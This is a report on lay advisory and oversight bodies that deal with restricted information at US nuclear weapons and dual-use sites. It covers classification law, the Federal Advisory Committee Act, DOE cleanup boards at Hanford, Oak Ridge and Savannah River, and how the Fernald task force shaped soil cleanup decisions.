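# Lay oversight bodies that work with restricted information in nuclear and dual-use programs

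## Secrecy rules and what makes an oversight body lay

Lay oversight bodies are boards, panels and committees on which residents, workers or other members of the public help review a program that affects them. Some deal with programs that governments run partly in secret, such as nuclear weapons plants, chemical weapons disposal and research on dangerous pathogens. The people who bear the risks of such a program are often not allowed to read its records. A family downwind of a weapons plant may want to know what the plant released, and a retired machinist with cancer may need to show what he handled at work, but the documents that would answer these questions may also describe how a weapon is made. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises a similar problem because the companies that build the models hold much of the evidence about their risks.

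In 2000 the US Congress created a program to compensate nuclear workers for radiation-induced cancer and other occupational illnesses, and it came to cover more than 300 facilities. The *Security Plan for the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program* (2009), from the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons complex, promised that the people judging claims would get the information they needed. It also warned that an adversary could learn a great deal about American weapons from the program's reports alone. Under the plan, a team that changes the quantity, location or physical form of material in a draft report must send the draft back for another security check. Anyone estimating a worker's radiation dose would want those same details.

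### Kinds of restricted information

Restricted information is any information that law, contract or policy keeps from the public. Only some of it is classified, which means that a government protects it for national security and allows access only to people with a security clearance who need it. The legal basis matters to an oversight body because it determines who could lift the restriction.

Much of what the US government classifies is national security information, which becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the conditions. An official with the authority to classify must find that the government owns or controls the information, that it belongs to one of eight subject areas (such as military plans or intelligence methods), and that its release could reasonably be expected to harm national security in a way the official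 can describe. The official then chooses a level, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and sets a date for declassification, in most cases no more than 25 years off. An official in significant doubt must leave the information unclassified, and no one may classify information to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment. Only people with authorized access to the information can use the order's procedure for challenging a bad classification. A resident who suspects that an agency is hiding a mistake must request the record or a declassification review without knowing what the record contains.

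The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, created a separate category for nuclear secrets, called Restricted Data, according to the Department of Energy (DOE) publication *Protecting the Nation's Nuclear Information*. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has since removed from the category. No official has to decide to make such information secret. Under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition counts as classified from the moment it exists, until DOE's Director of Classification rules on it, which is why it is commonly called "born classified".

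The presumption does not always hold, because the Code of Federal Regulations also requires a reasonable expectation that release would cause undue risk to the common defense and security. But it is still broad. The Secretary of Energy or the deputy can rule that information is Restricted Data even if a private person produced it without a government contract, and documents that contain Restricted Data never become public automatically with age.

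The definition's reference to producing nuclear material is the troublesome part for people who live near a weapons plant, because many of the plants did produce it. An earlier edition of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), barred officials from classifying information to delay its release if it bore solely on the environment or on public or worker health and safety. The word "solely" matters because a figure for how much uranium left a stack in a given year is health information, but it may also help an outsider work out how much the plant produced.

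Officials limit the circulation of controlled unclassified information, although it does not meet the tests for classification. The 2009 compensation plan names two types, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information and Official Use Only, and requires the same check of notes and drafts for these as for classified information. A board that has a way to handle classified records can therefore still receive a document that it is not allowed to publish.

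Trade secrets belong to companies, which can usually waive the protection, whereas no private party can waive it for a state secret. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, so commercial secrecy depends on several other laws, including the open-meetings law described below.

Scientific details that someone could misuse are harder to categorize. Dual-use research has legitimate purposes, but its results could also be misused to cause serious harm. The standard example is an experiment showing which mutations help a virus spread. Obama's order forbids classifying basic research without a clear connection to national security, so such findings commonly start out unclassified, held by university scientists and journal editors. Withholding them then depends on persuasion, funding terms and editorial judgment. The problem now extends to software. The National Institutes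 of Health's page on the US biosecurity advisory board, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, lists a request for advice on datasets and AI models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

### What a clearance gives

A security clearance records a judgment that the government can trust a person with classified information, but it does not entitle the holder to any particular document. *Access to Classified Information*, a presidential order, sets three conditions for access: a favorable decision after a background investigation, a demonstrated need to know, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The need-to-know rule limits cleared people to the information their task requires. The nondisclosure agreement is a contract not to reveal what they are shown, and the government can go to court over a breach.

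DOE's rules for the compensation program show how narrow a grant of access can be. Most of the classified records at issue are Secret Restricted Data, which require DOE's own authorization, the Q clearance. Members of the program's radiation advisory board can apply for one. In 2009 the department warned applicants that the process could take up to a year, during which they would see nothing classified. The clearance covers the compensation work and ends when the member leaves that work, unless another DOE program needs the person cleared. Weapons data is further divided into compartments called Sigma categories, and permission to access them lapses after a year.

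Clearance also restricts what members can say. Someone who has read only public documents can repeat everything in them, but a member who has read secret ones has to remember where each fact came from and submit to classification review, in which a government office checks notes, drafts or reports for secrets before release. Under the 2009 plan, a visiting team's notes from an active weapons site went to the local classification office before the notes left the site. A clearance also doesn't give members access to a company's trade secrets or a laboratory's unpublished results, because the owners decide who sees them.

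### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Clearance rules determine what an individual may read, while the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) governs how a group of outsiders may advise the US government. Congress passed FACA in 1972, after a House committee found that advisory groups were widely used without any overall policy. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) count 1,021 committees under the law in fiscal year 2023, 58 percent of them required by individual statutes. In general, FACA applies when the President or an agency sets up or controls a group to obtain its advice, and at least one member is not a federal employee.

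*Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), the core of the law in the U.S. Code, requires that a charter be filed before a committee can meet. The charter must state the committee's objectives, scope of activity, duties, expected cost and the official to whom it reports. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view and in the functions the committee performs. That wording reserves no seat for anyone without technical training, and a panel of scientists who disagree with one another could satisfy it. Meetings must be announced in advance and open to the public, and anyone may file a written statement. The public may also inspect the committee's papers, except those exempt under freedom-of-information law. A committee expires after two years unless it is renewed or a statute provides otherwise.

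An agency head can close all or part of a meeting, but only in writing and with reasons. The reasons must come from a list of ten in the Government in the Sunshine Act, the open-meetings law of 1976, which is part of *Government Organization and Employees*, in the U.S. Code. The list includes:

- properly classified matters;
- matters that another statute keeps secret, which is the natural heading for Restricted Data;
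- trade secrets and confidential commercial information;
- personal details whose release would clearly invade someone's privacy;
- information whose early release would seriously frustrate a proposed agency action.

No item on the list covers an unclassified scientific detail merely because someone could misuse it. An agency that wanted to close a meeting for that reason would have to justify it under another item, perhaps the one for disclosures that would frustrate a proposed action. A committee that meets in closed session must still keep detailed minutes and publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

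Even in a meeting closed to the public, committee members must have a clearance and a need to know before anyone can show them classified records. FACA gives a committee no right to an agency's files.

The agency also has some control over meetings through the designated federal officer, a government employee assigned to each committee. A committee can meet only if this officer has called or approved the meeting and someone in that role attends. The officer approves the agenda, except for committees that advise the President, and may adjourn a meeting when they judge that to be in the public interest. In December 2025, the General Services Administration's *Federal Management Regulation* (2025) cut and consolidated the detailed rules for advisory committees, but the officer's powers remain in *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the same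 rules, agency heads must protect a committee's independent judgment from improper influence, including influence from whoever appointed the members. That duty is in tension with the officer's powers, since an officer can keep a subject from coming up without changing a draft recommendation.

FACA has gaps that matter for secret programs. It exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt committees of the Director's own office on national security grounds. Its rules generally do not apply to a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee, so a few members can study sensitive records in private as long as the full committee deliberates on their findings. The law also does not cover groups that advise state or local officials, or panels that a private company sets up and runs for itself.

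### Who counts as lay

A lay member sits on a body as a resident, worker or member of the public, and not for technical expertise in its subject. Someone who has that expertise can still be a lay member, as a few cases show.

A shopkeeper who lives near a contaminated site and takes a community seat is plainly a layperson. DOE's cleanup boards, the local chapters of an advisory board on nuclear site cleanup, are designed around such members.

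A lay member can have relevant knowledge and a security clearance. A plant worker, for example, may know more than any visiting scientist about how crews handled the drums, and may have held a Q clearance for decades. The worker is still a lay member if the seat exists to bring in workers' experience.

Whether a retired engineer who lives nearby counts as a lay member depends on why she was appointed. If she holds a community seat, she is a lay member whose ability to read technical drawings helps the others. If the agency picked her to check its groundwater model, she is an expert. Official guidance does not always separate the two roles. The Department of Energy's *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board Policies Desk Reference* (2022) calls for a cross-section of people who are affected, interested and, where appropriate, qualified. A board could fill its community seats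 with former plant engineers and still formally count as lay, so it is worth checking who holds the seats as well as what the charter calls them.

A bioethicist in a "public perspective" seat is difficult to classify, but is better classed as an expert than as a lay member. The biosecurity board's 2024 charter, on the NIH page, lists public perspective last among 21 optional fields of expertise, and all voting members serve as subject matter experts. A bioethicist in that seat may argue skillfully for the public's interests, but she is there for her professional knowledge of research ethics, and ethics is one of the fields the charter lists first. A definition of "lay" loose enough to include her would make almost any scientific panel with an ethicist on it a lay body.

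### Advice, oversight and decision

All of these groups are commonly called oversight bodies, but in law most of the American ones only advise. Officials are free to reject their advice, and under FACA only the President or a federal officer can decide what to do about a matter on which a committee reports. Oversight requires more than advice, because the body must check what a program does and have some means of getting the facts and making officials answer for them. Decision is the power to permit, stop or pay for something. A committee that mainly makes or carries out government decisions needs specific authority from a statute or the President, and FACA does not normally apply to it.

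A group can do one of these without the others. Residents who tell an agency how they would like to use a piece of land after cleanup are giving advice, and no one would say they were overseeing the cleanup. An advisory board that gets hold of the monitoring data, publishes what it finds and forces a reply comes close to oversight, whatever its charter calls it. Four questions help to place a body:

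1. What may it consider? The charter sets the outer limit, and whoever controls the agenda sets the working one.
2. What can its members see? Some read the underlying records, and others hear only a briefing that officials have prepared.
3. What can they say afterwards? Members who cannot explain their reasons in public are asking their neighbors to take the conclusion on trust.
4. Who must respond? Under FACA the President or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what will happen to the public recommendations of a presidential committee, but the Act puts no such duty on an agency that receives advice from its own committee. DOE tells its field offices to try to answer the cleanup boards within 90 days, which is a target and not a right.

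The second question has had four main answers, each a different form of access:

- Public material only: every member works from documents that anyone may read.
- Delegates: one or a few people see the restricted information for the wider group and report to it what may be said.
- Cleared members: the members themselves hold clearances and read the classified records that their task requires.
- Closed expert session: specialists examine the restricted material in a meeting that shuts out the public, and everyone else receives their conclusions.

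## Cleanup boards at US nuclear weapons sites and the information they receive

DOE's cleanup boards work only from public material. Lack of access to classified records rarely hinders their work, because they advise on contamination from past work and not on the weapons themselves. Residents can debate whether a field should become a nature preserve or an industrial park without knowing how the weapons were built. But DOE decides what counts as cleanup, and weapons work continues at several of the sites.

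### Origin

The Department of Energy (DOE) created its Office of Environmental Management in 1989 to clean up after decades of nuclear weapons production. In 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical questions for Congress, argued in a report that the cleanup needed a decision process acceptable to everyone with a stake in it. *Site-Specific Advisory Board Final Guidance* (1996), written by DOE and the Environmental Protection Agency, cites that report as one origin of the boards.

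The other was a dialogue that DOE joined in 1992. The Keystone Center, a nonprofit that manages environmental conflicts, convened it to work out how agencies should make cleanup decisions at federal sites. *US DOE's Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board* (Nielson and Brennan, 2009) lists federal agencies, states, tribes, local governments, unions and environmental groups among the participants. In its interim report of February 1993, the group recommended a board for each site.

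On May 16, 1994, the White House budget office and the General Services Administration approved a charter for one national board with local chapters. The Department of Energy expected about 400 members, with 15 to 30 at each site. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, all the local boards together count as one committee. Nielson and Brennan, who worked in the department's cleanup office, attribute this structure to a worry in Congress and the White House that the government had too many advisory committees.

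Eight local boards remain, covering Hanford (Washington State), Los Alamos (through the northern New Mexico board), Savannah River (South Carolina), Oak Ridge (Tennessee), Portsmouth (Ohio), Paducah (Kentucky) and the cleanup sites in Idaho and Nevada. The boards at Fernald in Ohio and Rocky Flats in Colorado disbanded after DOE finished the cleanup there in 2006.

### The 2026 charter

The Department of Energy (DOE) filed the current version of its *Advisory Board Charter* with Congress on March 31, 2026. The charter provides for about 160 members, who serve without pay for at most six years. Most must live or work in counties near a cleanup site, and they need no expertise. Their duties are "solely advisory in nature", and they give advice when the head of the cleanup office or a site's field manager asks for it. DOE puts the cost at about $2.9 million a year, including about $89,000 to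 reimburse members for travel and similar expenses.

Members often have expertise anyway. Robert Hull, who chaired a committee of the northern New Mexico board, told state legislators in 2021 that 17 of the board's 29 members had a master's degree or a doctorate (Hull, 2021, *Presentation to the New Mexico Legislature*). Members of Hanford's board, unlike those of the others, have represented organizations. The Hanford Advisory Board's *Building Trust through Public Involvement* (2026), from the year DOE reorganized the board, lists counties, union councils, environmental groups, tribes and Oregon's energy department among the seat holders.

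The 2026 charter lists cleanup, waste, surplus facilities, future land use, long-term stewardship, communications and budget priorities as subjects for advice. Earlier charters also listed nuclear materials, which at these sites mainly means plutonium and uranium. The table compares the 2026 charter with three earlier Department of Energy charters: *Advisory Board Charter* (April 2024), *Advisory Board Charter* (2020) and an older, undated one, *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board*.

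| Charter | Nuclear materials | Risk assessment | Members | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, before 2020 | Only "non-stockpile" materials | Named | About 200 | $4.4 million |
| 2020 | Named, together with waste | Named | About 200 | $3.8 million |
| 2024 | Named, together with waste | Named as a possible request | About 200 | $4.2 million |
| 2026 | Not named | Not named | About 160 | $2.9 million |

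The boards had used the older wording in February 2020, when their chairs jointly sent DOE a recommendation on the disposition of nuclear materials. The Department of Energy (2020) replied in writing 88 days later. Under the 2026 charter a manager could still ask for advice on plutonium, because the list of subjects only gives examples. A board that wants to raise plutonium on its own initiative has a weaker case, since it can no longer cite the older wording. DOE gave no reason in the charter for the omission and may simply have been shortening the list. The Department of Energy's *EM Site-Specific Advisory Board* page still has the older list.

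### From briefing to reply

In 2025, as item 3 on its work plan for the year, the Nevada board considered what to include in a communication plan for the transition of cleanup sites at the Nevada National Security Site, the former nuclear test site. Under the Department of Energy's (DOE) 2022 operating rules, the board helps write the work plan, but headquarters must concur and the field office gives final approval. DOE has therefore already agreed to discuss any subject on the work plan.

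The board then receives a briefing, usually prepared by DOE employees or contractors. Headquarters reviews presentations "as required". The rules do not define what reviewers should look for, so they could be checking for secrets, errors or embarrassing admissions. Some boards also hear from critics. Hull's slides show that speakers from two advocacy groups, Nuclear Watch New Mexico and the Southwest Research and Information Center, addressed the northern New Mexico board in 2014 and 2015.

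Under the 1996 guidance, site offices were to give the public any document they gave a board. Whoever prepares a briefing therefore has to remove classified information and controlled unclassified information, such as the details of a plant's security, before members see it. The operating rules do not require anyone to tell members what has been removed. Members can ask DOE to pay for an independent technical review, which may catch a bad calculation, but a reviewer without a clearance reads the same edited documents.

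Many boards then have a subcommittee draft the advice. A federal employee must attend the subcommittee's meetings, and members of the public may join it as long as board members outnumber them. Only the full board can send the advice to DOE. The Nevada board discussed its question at full meetings on June 18 and September 10, 2025, and its chair, Mark Hilton, wrote to DOE on September 11. DOE replied on November 4, well within the 90-day target, in its *Response to the Nevada Site Specific Advisory Board (NSSAB) Recommendation* (2025).

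The operating rules also say that DOE should clearly accept or reject each recommendation, give a timetable for anything it accepts, and offer reasons and possible alternatives for anything it rejects. DOE's actual replies can be less definite. In 2014 the Oak Ridge board recommended steps to accompany new waste disposal capacity, including a trust fund for the long-term care of the site. Oak Ridge Today (2014) reported that DOE said the fund depended on Tennessee's agreement, but that DOE would remain responsible for the site with or without a fund.

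### Subjects outside the boards' scope

Cleanup and weapons work often share a site. *U.S. DOE's Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board* (Borak, Gilliland and colleagues, 2015), written by cleanup office staff, acknowledges that continuing missions complicate the job of most boards. The limits on the boards differ from site to site.

Hull told the legislators that the northern New Mexico board addresses only "legacy waste" at Los Alamos, meaning waste from before October 1989, when fiscal year 1990 began. The board does not address similar waste produced later, even if it is stored in the same building. It also does not address Sandia National Laboratories, and it considers the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the underground repository in New Mexico, only for the legacy waste that Los Alamos sends there.

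The Savannah River board deals with cleanup, but not with tritium (a radioactive gas used in weapons) or plutonium pits (the cores of nuclear weapons), because those belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), DOE's weapons agency, according to SRS Watch's *SRS Citizens Advisory Board to Meet Sept. 16-17 at Univ. South Carolina* (2024). SRS Watch opposes the planned pit plant at the site and complains that DOE's cleanup office controls the board tightly.

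Surplus plutonium has been an exception at the Savannah River Site (SRS), where the Citizens Advisory Board (CAB) could discuss it but not plutonium intended for weapons. The board's *Nuclear Materials Committee* page describes a committee that studied material left over from weapons production and no longer needed for its original purpose, though DOE did not class it as waste. In 2016 the board heard a presentation on downblending, which means diluting plutonium before disposal. Members told Weapons Complex Monitor that they left with more questions than answers (*SRS CAB Members Critical of Downblending Presentation*, 2016).

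The board also depends on DOE for information about the site's future. As the NNSA prepared to take over Savannah River from the cleanup office, Jimmy McMillian, a cleanup official, promised to keep members informed and said DOE would share information once it was "concrete" and "valid", Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported. The board may have little left to advise on by then.

Formal refusals are hard to find in the boards' records, partly because of the procedure. A board doesn't write to DOE about a subject that never reaches its work plan, so DOE has no request to reject. The 1996 guidance also told site offices to refer questions unrelated to cleanup, such as a resident's question about weapons, to other officials, so the board doesn't vote on them.

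The Hanford Advisory Board's *Revised Meeting Summary* (1998), which covers a December meeting, records a request that DOE resisted. Congress had ordered DOE to set up an Office of River Protection to manage Hanford's tanks of radioactive waste, and DOE had 90 days to give Congress a plan for the office. A board committee asked DOE to publish the plan before submitting it. Jackson Kinzer, the office's acting head, replied that DOE would then miss its deadline. He did not mention secrecy, and the plan was plainly about cleanup.

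Commercial secrecy came up at the same meeting. BNFL, the contractor for turning the tank waste into glass, invited outsiders to its management meetings and said it would withhold only information valuable to its competitors. A board can still face this kind of restriction when weapons are outside its scope.

### Classified files at Oak Ridge

A board can rely on public documents only if those documents leave out nothing important about the contamination. At Oak Ridge, DOE and its regulators agreed on a way to check. United Cleanup Oak Ridge's *Federal Facility Agreement Appendix I-5 Information Assessment for Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2022), by the site's cleanup contractor, reprints the procedure as amended in June 1994. It applies to each operable unit, an area that DOE handles as one cleanup project:

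1. The project team interviews people who know the area's past and present operations, and searches for every related document, classified or not.
2. The team lists what it found and explains how it searched.
3. The team gives a reason for setting aside any item as irrelevant. Before dropping a classified substance from consideration, it must record where the substance was, how much there was and whether any could have escaped.
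4. For a secret that does matter to the cleanup, the team explains how the cleanup documents will deal with it, and whether reviewers without clearances will get a sanitized version or an abstract.

The regulators receive the unclassified part of this work before the workshop that plans the investigation. The classified part stays at a suitable location, where staff with the right clearance and a need to know can read it. The regulators' cleared employees can therefore check the contractor's reasons against the files. Residents receive the sanitized version, if one exists. The regulators' staff see the classified material somewhat as delegates of the residents would, but residents do not choose them, and the procedure does not require them to report back to the community.

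For Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2022, the contractor relied on the knowledge of its classification officer, David Hamrin, instead of listing documents. Hamrin had held the same post at the laboratory from 1998 to 2013. The contractor concluded that investigators could identify all the possible contaminants from unclassified documents. It attached a history of the laboratory's secret work by Arvin Quist, who wrote that nearly everything there was classified during the Second World War and almost nothing was by 2000.

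Few people could have known those files better than Hamrin, but he worked for the cleanup contractor and was vouching for records he had once overseen. The conclusion also covers only which substances might be present, while a neighbor would also want to know how much of each there is and where it went. And the laboratory is an easier test than a site that still makes weapons parts, because so much of its work is now public.

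Residents gained a document that they are allowed to read. A stamp on its cover names the reviewer who confirmed that it contained no classified or controlled nuclear information. Residents can see the grounds for this assurance but cannot test it.

### The Hanford Openness Workshops

At Hanford, which made plutonium from 1944 until the late 1980s, citizens pressed DOE to release the records themselves. Mary Lou Blazek of the Oregon Office of Energy said in the University of Washington's *Public workshops to help U.S. Department of Energy improve information access* (1997) that for many years DOE "effectively banned the public from seeing documents" about radioactive and chemical releases there. DOE released thousands of pages in 1986, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary promised much more in the 1990s.

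DOE had adopted a policy that all environmental, safety and health information was unclassified in principle, but the National Academies pointed out that a document containing such information might also contain a weapons secret. Someone with a clearance therefore had to read each document closely before DOE could release it. DOE had limited money for this work and had to decide which documents to review first. The National Academies called that choice a policy or value judgment on which the public should have substantial input. Residents can give this input without a clearance, for example by saying that DOE should review records of releases to the river before records of reactor design.

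The workshops gave citizens a way to make such requests. Public interest groups, tribes, DOE's Hanford office, the states of Washington and Oregon and a university research consortium ran them together, according to the Hanford Advisory Board's *Openness* (1998). One stated goal was to set priorities for declassification. Participants met for four one-day sessions between October 1997 and May 1998, which cost about $10,000 plus donated time. They made 51 recommendations, including that DOE streamline declassification and speed it up with electronic tools, protect employees who raised concerns, and tie 5 to 6 percent of contractors' fees to their record on openness.

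Blazek presented the results to the Hanford board in December 1998. She reported that DOE had added more than 270,000 pages to OpenNet, its public database, during the year, but that money for declassification was tight. She did not say how many of those pages DOE had released because of the workshops.

The board discussed a letter of advice that its Public Involvement Committee had drafted in support of the recommendations. Gordon Rogers objected that linking fees to openness was micromanagement, and three members then edited the text. Norm Buske, an alternate for the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group, argued that the report would perpetuate the culture of secrecy and gave DOE credit it had not earned. He abstained, and the other members adopted the letter, which endorsed the concepts behind the 51 recommendations without backing all of them.

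A second series of workshops followed in 1999 under the theme "Is Openness Working?" The Hanford Advisory Board's later letter *Openness* says that participants saw progress in many areas but concluded that openness was "not truly institutionalized" at DOE. The workshops had the same weakness, because participants could press for records but DOE's classification officers still decided what to release, and DOE set the budget for reviewing it.

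### Whether cleanup can do without secrets

There is a good case for the boards' design. The 1996 guidance asked boards for the public's principles, priorities and values, and advised them to concentrate on major policy issues, as Fernald's board did when it chose to work on the future use of the site instead of reviewing every technical report. To settle whether people will ever live on a piece of land, members need accurate figures for what is in the soil, but they do not need to know how the plant shaped its uranium.

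Critics can reply that honest figures may depend on secret information, because a plant's waste can reveal its output. The Oak Ridge procedure contains instructions for "classified compounds of concern", so it allows for the possibility that a contaminant's identity is secret. The laboratory's assessment resolves that concern for one site, but only for the names of the contaminants. Quantities are more difficult, because a secret production figure may be the best evidence of how much waste is in the ground. A board that works only from public documents cannot tell a cautious estimate from one that omits such a figure.

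The other objection concerns future work at the sites. In a comment to the Savannah River board, SRS Watch (2020) noted that DOE had agreed with South Carolina to remove 9.5 metric tons of plutonium from the site. It put the amount already there at 11.5 tons, and said that DOE planned to bring in about 35 more, some for disposal and some for pits. The group, which was campaigning against the pit plant, asked the board to watch the issue closely. The problem exists whatever one thinks of the plant. New plutonium work creates new waste and takes up land, so members who recommend priorities for the site without considering it are working from an incomplete plan.

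Clearances would not solve this, because much of the relevant information is already public and the boards lack permission to advise on it. For example, Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Settlement Agreement and Exhibits* (2025), a court filing, gives the planned output as at least 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River. People who wanted to contest pit production have gone to court instead. SRS Watch, Nuclear Watch New Mexico and another group sued after arguing that the NNSA owed the public a full new environmental review of making pits at two sites, and the parties settled in January 2025. In August 2026 Nuclear Watch New Mexico announced a suit for a study of how the NNSA manages the pit program, according to its *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*.

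Renewed production can also bring secrecy back to a cleanup site. At the Hanford meeting in 1998, a member, Jim Watts, asked whether DOE could undo its progress on openness if the site took on military production again. Blazek replied that there would be more classified documents. Alice Murphy of DOE said she did not think the department would use production as a reason to keep waste secret, but the board had no way to verify this.

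## What the cleanup boards changed

The cleanup boards have sent the Department of Energy (DOE) hundreds of recommendations since 1994, but it is hard to tell how these changed what DOE did. Borak and Hruska, who worked in the cleanup office, wrote in *How the U.S. DOE's Environmental Management Program Engages the Public* (2016) that the boards' impact was "hard to quantify", but that the recommendations at least help DOE gauge which issues matter to the communities around its sites.

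### Why influence is hard to measure

An agency may accept a recommendation to do what it had already planned. If a board recommends that DOE demolish a building next year and the demolition is already budgeted, the board will record an accepted recommendation that changed nothing.

Boards may also limit themselves to advice that DOE is likely to accept. According to Borak and Hruska, before the Nevada board settles its yearly work plan, DOE staff outline five to ten issues on which they would like a recommendation, along with the available options. New members at Savannah River learn how to write recommendations that fit the system. Volunteers need this help, but it also steers them toward questions that DOE is ready to answer. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean that a board is persuasive or that it has learned to recommend what DOE will accept.

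Formal records can also understate a board's influence, because DOE may drop a bad idea after an informal talk with board members, before anyone writes a recommendation against it. Bradbury, Branch and Malone (2003), in *An Evaluation of DOE-EM Public Participation Programs*, interviewed people at seven sites, who said that informal talks with DOE staff were especially useful early on, when they could still affect which options DOE considered.

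Some advice is worded too loosely to trace. Bradbury and Branch (1999) report in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Local Site-Specific Advisory Boards* that the Idaho board reviewed its own recommendations and concluded that it had framed many of them in a way that made a response hard to demonstrate.

To judge whether a particular piece of advice mattered, it helps to compare five things:

1. The plan before the advice: what the agency had already decided, budgeted or drafted.
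2. The advice: what the board asked for, and how that differed from the plan.
3. The written reply: whether the agency agreed, and whether it gave the advice as a reason.
4. The decision: what the agency then signed, paid for or built, which may not match the reply.
5. Other pressures at the time: lawsuits, regulators, budgets or politics that could have produced the same result.

Evidence of a board's influence is strongest when an agency changed an existing plan toward the board's advice and no other pressure explains the change. When the advice matched the existing plan, the agency's acceptance shows only that they agreed, though the board's support may still have made the plan easier to carry out.

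### The Fernald citizens' task force

The plant at Fernald, near Cincinnati, made uranium metal for the weapons program from 1952 to 1989. It contaminated the soil and the aquifer that supplies much of the region's drinking water. In 1993 DOE set up the Fernald Citizens Task Force, which later became the site's cleanup board. Its members were residents, local officials, union leaders, plant employees and other community leaders. The task force had to answer four questions: what the site should become, how much contamination could stay, where the waste should go, and what DOE should do first.

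The Task Force delivered its answers in August 1995, according to *The Fernald Citizens Task Force*, a conference paper by people from DOE, the site contractor, the University of Cincinnati and a consulting firm. By then the government had made two large decisions about disposal. A record of decision dated March 1 called for sending the contents of six waste pits to a disposal site elsewhere (EPA 1995). Another, dated June 8, called for an engineered disposal facility at Fernald for material from a landfill, sludge ponds and ash piles (EPA 1995). The government had not yet decided what to do about the soil. In the waste pit decision, EPA had promised to review the cleanup levels in light of the Task Force's advice on future land use.

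Land use mattered because it determined how much soil DOE would have to dig up. Carr, Jewett and colleagues (1996), in *Technical Approach to Finalizing Sensible Soil Cleanup Levels*, who worked for DOE and its contractors, describe four options that the engineers drew up with the Task Force's discussions in mind:

- farms anywhere on the 1,050-acre property;
- farms everywhere except in a disposal area;
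- parks or businesses, but no farms or homes, outside a disposal area;
- no public use of any of the property.

For each option, the engineers worked out how uranium would reach a hypothetical person on the land. A farm family would eat vegetables, meat and milk produced there. A park visitor would only touch the soil, take in a little dust and receive some direct radiation. To keep the added lifetime risk of cancer to one in a million, the soil could contain no more than 1.3 parts per million of uranium for the farm family and 77 for a visitor to an undeveloped park. Natural soil in the area contains up to about 3.7 parts per million, so the farming limit was lower than some of the local background.

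Even with a park planned for the site, DOE had to limit how much uranium it left behind. To protect the aquifer, the engineers also set a ceiling of 20 parts per million where the uranium dissolved easily, mainly in the old production area, and 100 elsewhere.

Members could weigh these options without training in radiation physics or access to secret information. The Task Force observed that the risk from contaminated soil was real but seldom imminent, and that DOE would have to put any soils it dug up somewhere else, though "no place is eager to host them". DOE and its contractors had measured the contamination by sampling the soil, and even the plant's total output, more than 500 million pounds of uranium metal products, was public.

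The Task Force advised against a return to farming. It also supported shipping the smaller amount of highly contaminated waste away and keeping the larger amount of lightly contaminated waste in the on-site facility. In January 1996 DOE and EPA signed a decision on the soil that followed both recommendations. Bradbury and colleagues write that DOE and the regulators adopted the 1995 report's recommendations "almost in their entirety". For neighboring farmland the agencies settled on 50 parts per million, because the one-in-a-million standard would have meant disturbing up to 11 square miles.

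The Task Force's final report came after the disposal decisions of March and June 1995, so it cannot have caused them. But its members had been meeting since 1993, and Carr and colleagues say that DOE tried to take account of their discussions during that time. The evidence of its influence on land use is better, since the agencies had formally left the soil levels open, waited for the Task Force's advice and then followed it. Even so, almost nobody who commented wanted farms on the site, so DOE might have reached the same decision through ordinary public hearings.

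There was also plenty of outside pressure. EPA describes lawsuits by the state, residents and workers, national media attention, and mounting political pressure to close the plant and clean it up. That pressure explains why DOE had to act, but not why the neighbors accepted a permanent disposal facility when they could have insisted that DOE take everything away.

The Task Force probably had its largest effect on that acceptance. Bradbury and colleagues credit it with getting the community to agree to on-site disposal, and Carr and colleagues say its public meetings were key to helping people understand the trade-offs. By contrast, people at Rocky Flats in Colorado argued for seven years over soil levels that DOE and the regulators adopted despite opposition from nearby communities, according to *The Politics of Cleanup* (Kirshenberg, Kalomiris and colleagues, 2007). Fernald did have advantages,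 including a small site, no continuing weapons mission and a community with little history of internal conflict.

### The savings claimed at Fernald

Carr and colleagues estimated that the Fernald decision saved more than $3.6 billion. They worked for DOE and its contractors and had helped prepare the plan they were describing. They compared it with the most expensive option they had studied, in which DOE would have cleaned the whole property for farming, to the one-in-a-million standard, and shipped all the contaminated soil away.

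They also published cost estimates for other options. The option closest to the chosen plan, with an undeveloped park and an on-site disposal facility, would cost about $420 million. The table shows the cost of each of five alternatives minus that figure.

| Alternative | Estimated cost | Difference from the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| Farming anywhere, one-in-a-million risk, soil shipped away | $4.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
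| Farming outside a disposal area, one-in-a-million risk, facility on site | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Farming anywhere, one-in-100,000 risk, soil shipped away | $1.1 billion | $680 million |
| Undeveloped park, more contaminated soil shipped away, the rest under an earth cover | $610 million | $190 million |
| Farming outside a disposal area, one-in-100,000 risk, facility on site | $560 million | $140 million |

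The size of the saving depends on what DOE would have done without the Task Force. DOE had already chosen an on-site facility for other waste in June 1995, so it was unlikely to ship all the soil away. If DOE would have built the facility and cleaned the remaining land for farming, choosing a park instead saved between $140 million and $1.7 billion, depending on the risk standard. If DOE would have ruled out farming anyway, the Task Force saved little on the soil, though it may have spared DOE years of dispute.

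According to Bradbury and colleagues, DOE shortened the schedule for the whole Fernald cleanup from 25 years to ten and lowered the expected cost from $7.2 billion to $4.1 billion. The advisers deserve only part of the credit. Kirshenberg and colleagues, who studied faster cleanups for an association of communities near DOE sites, list steady funding from Congress, new contracts and better technology among the causes.

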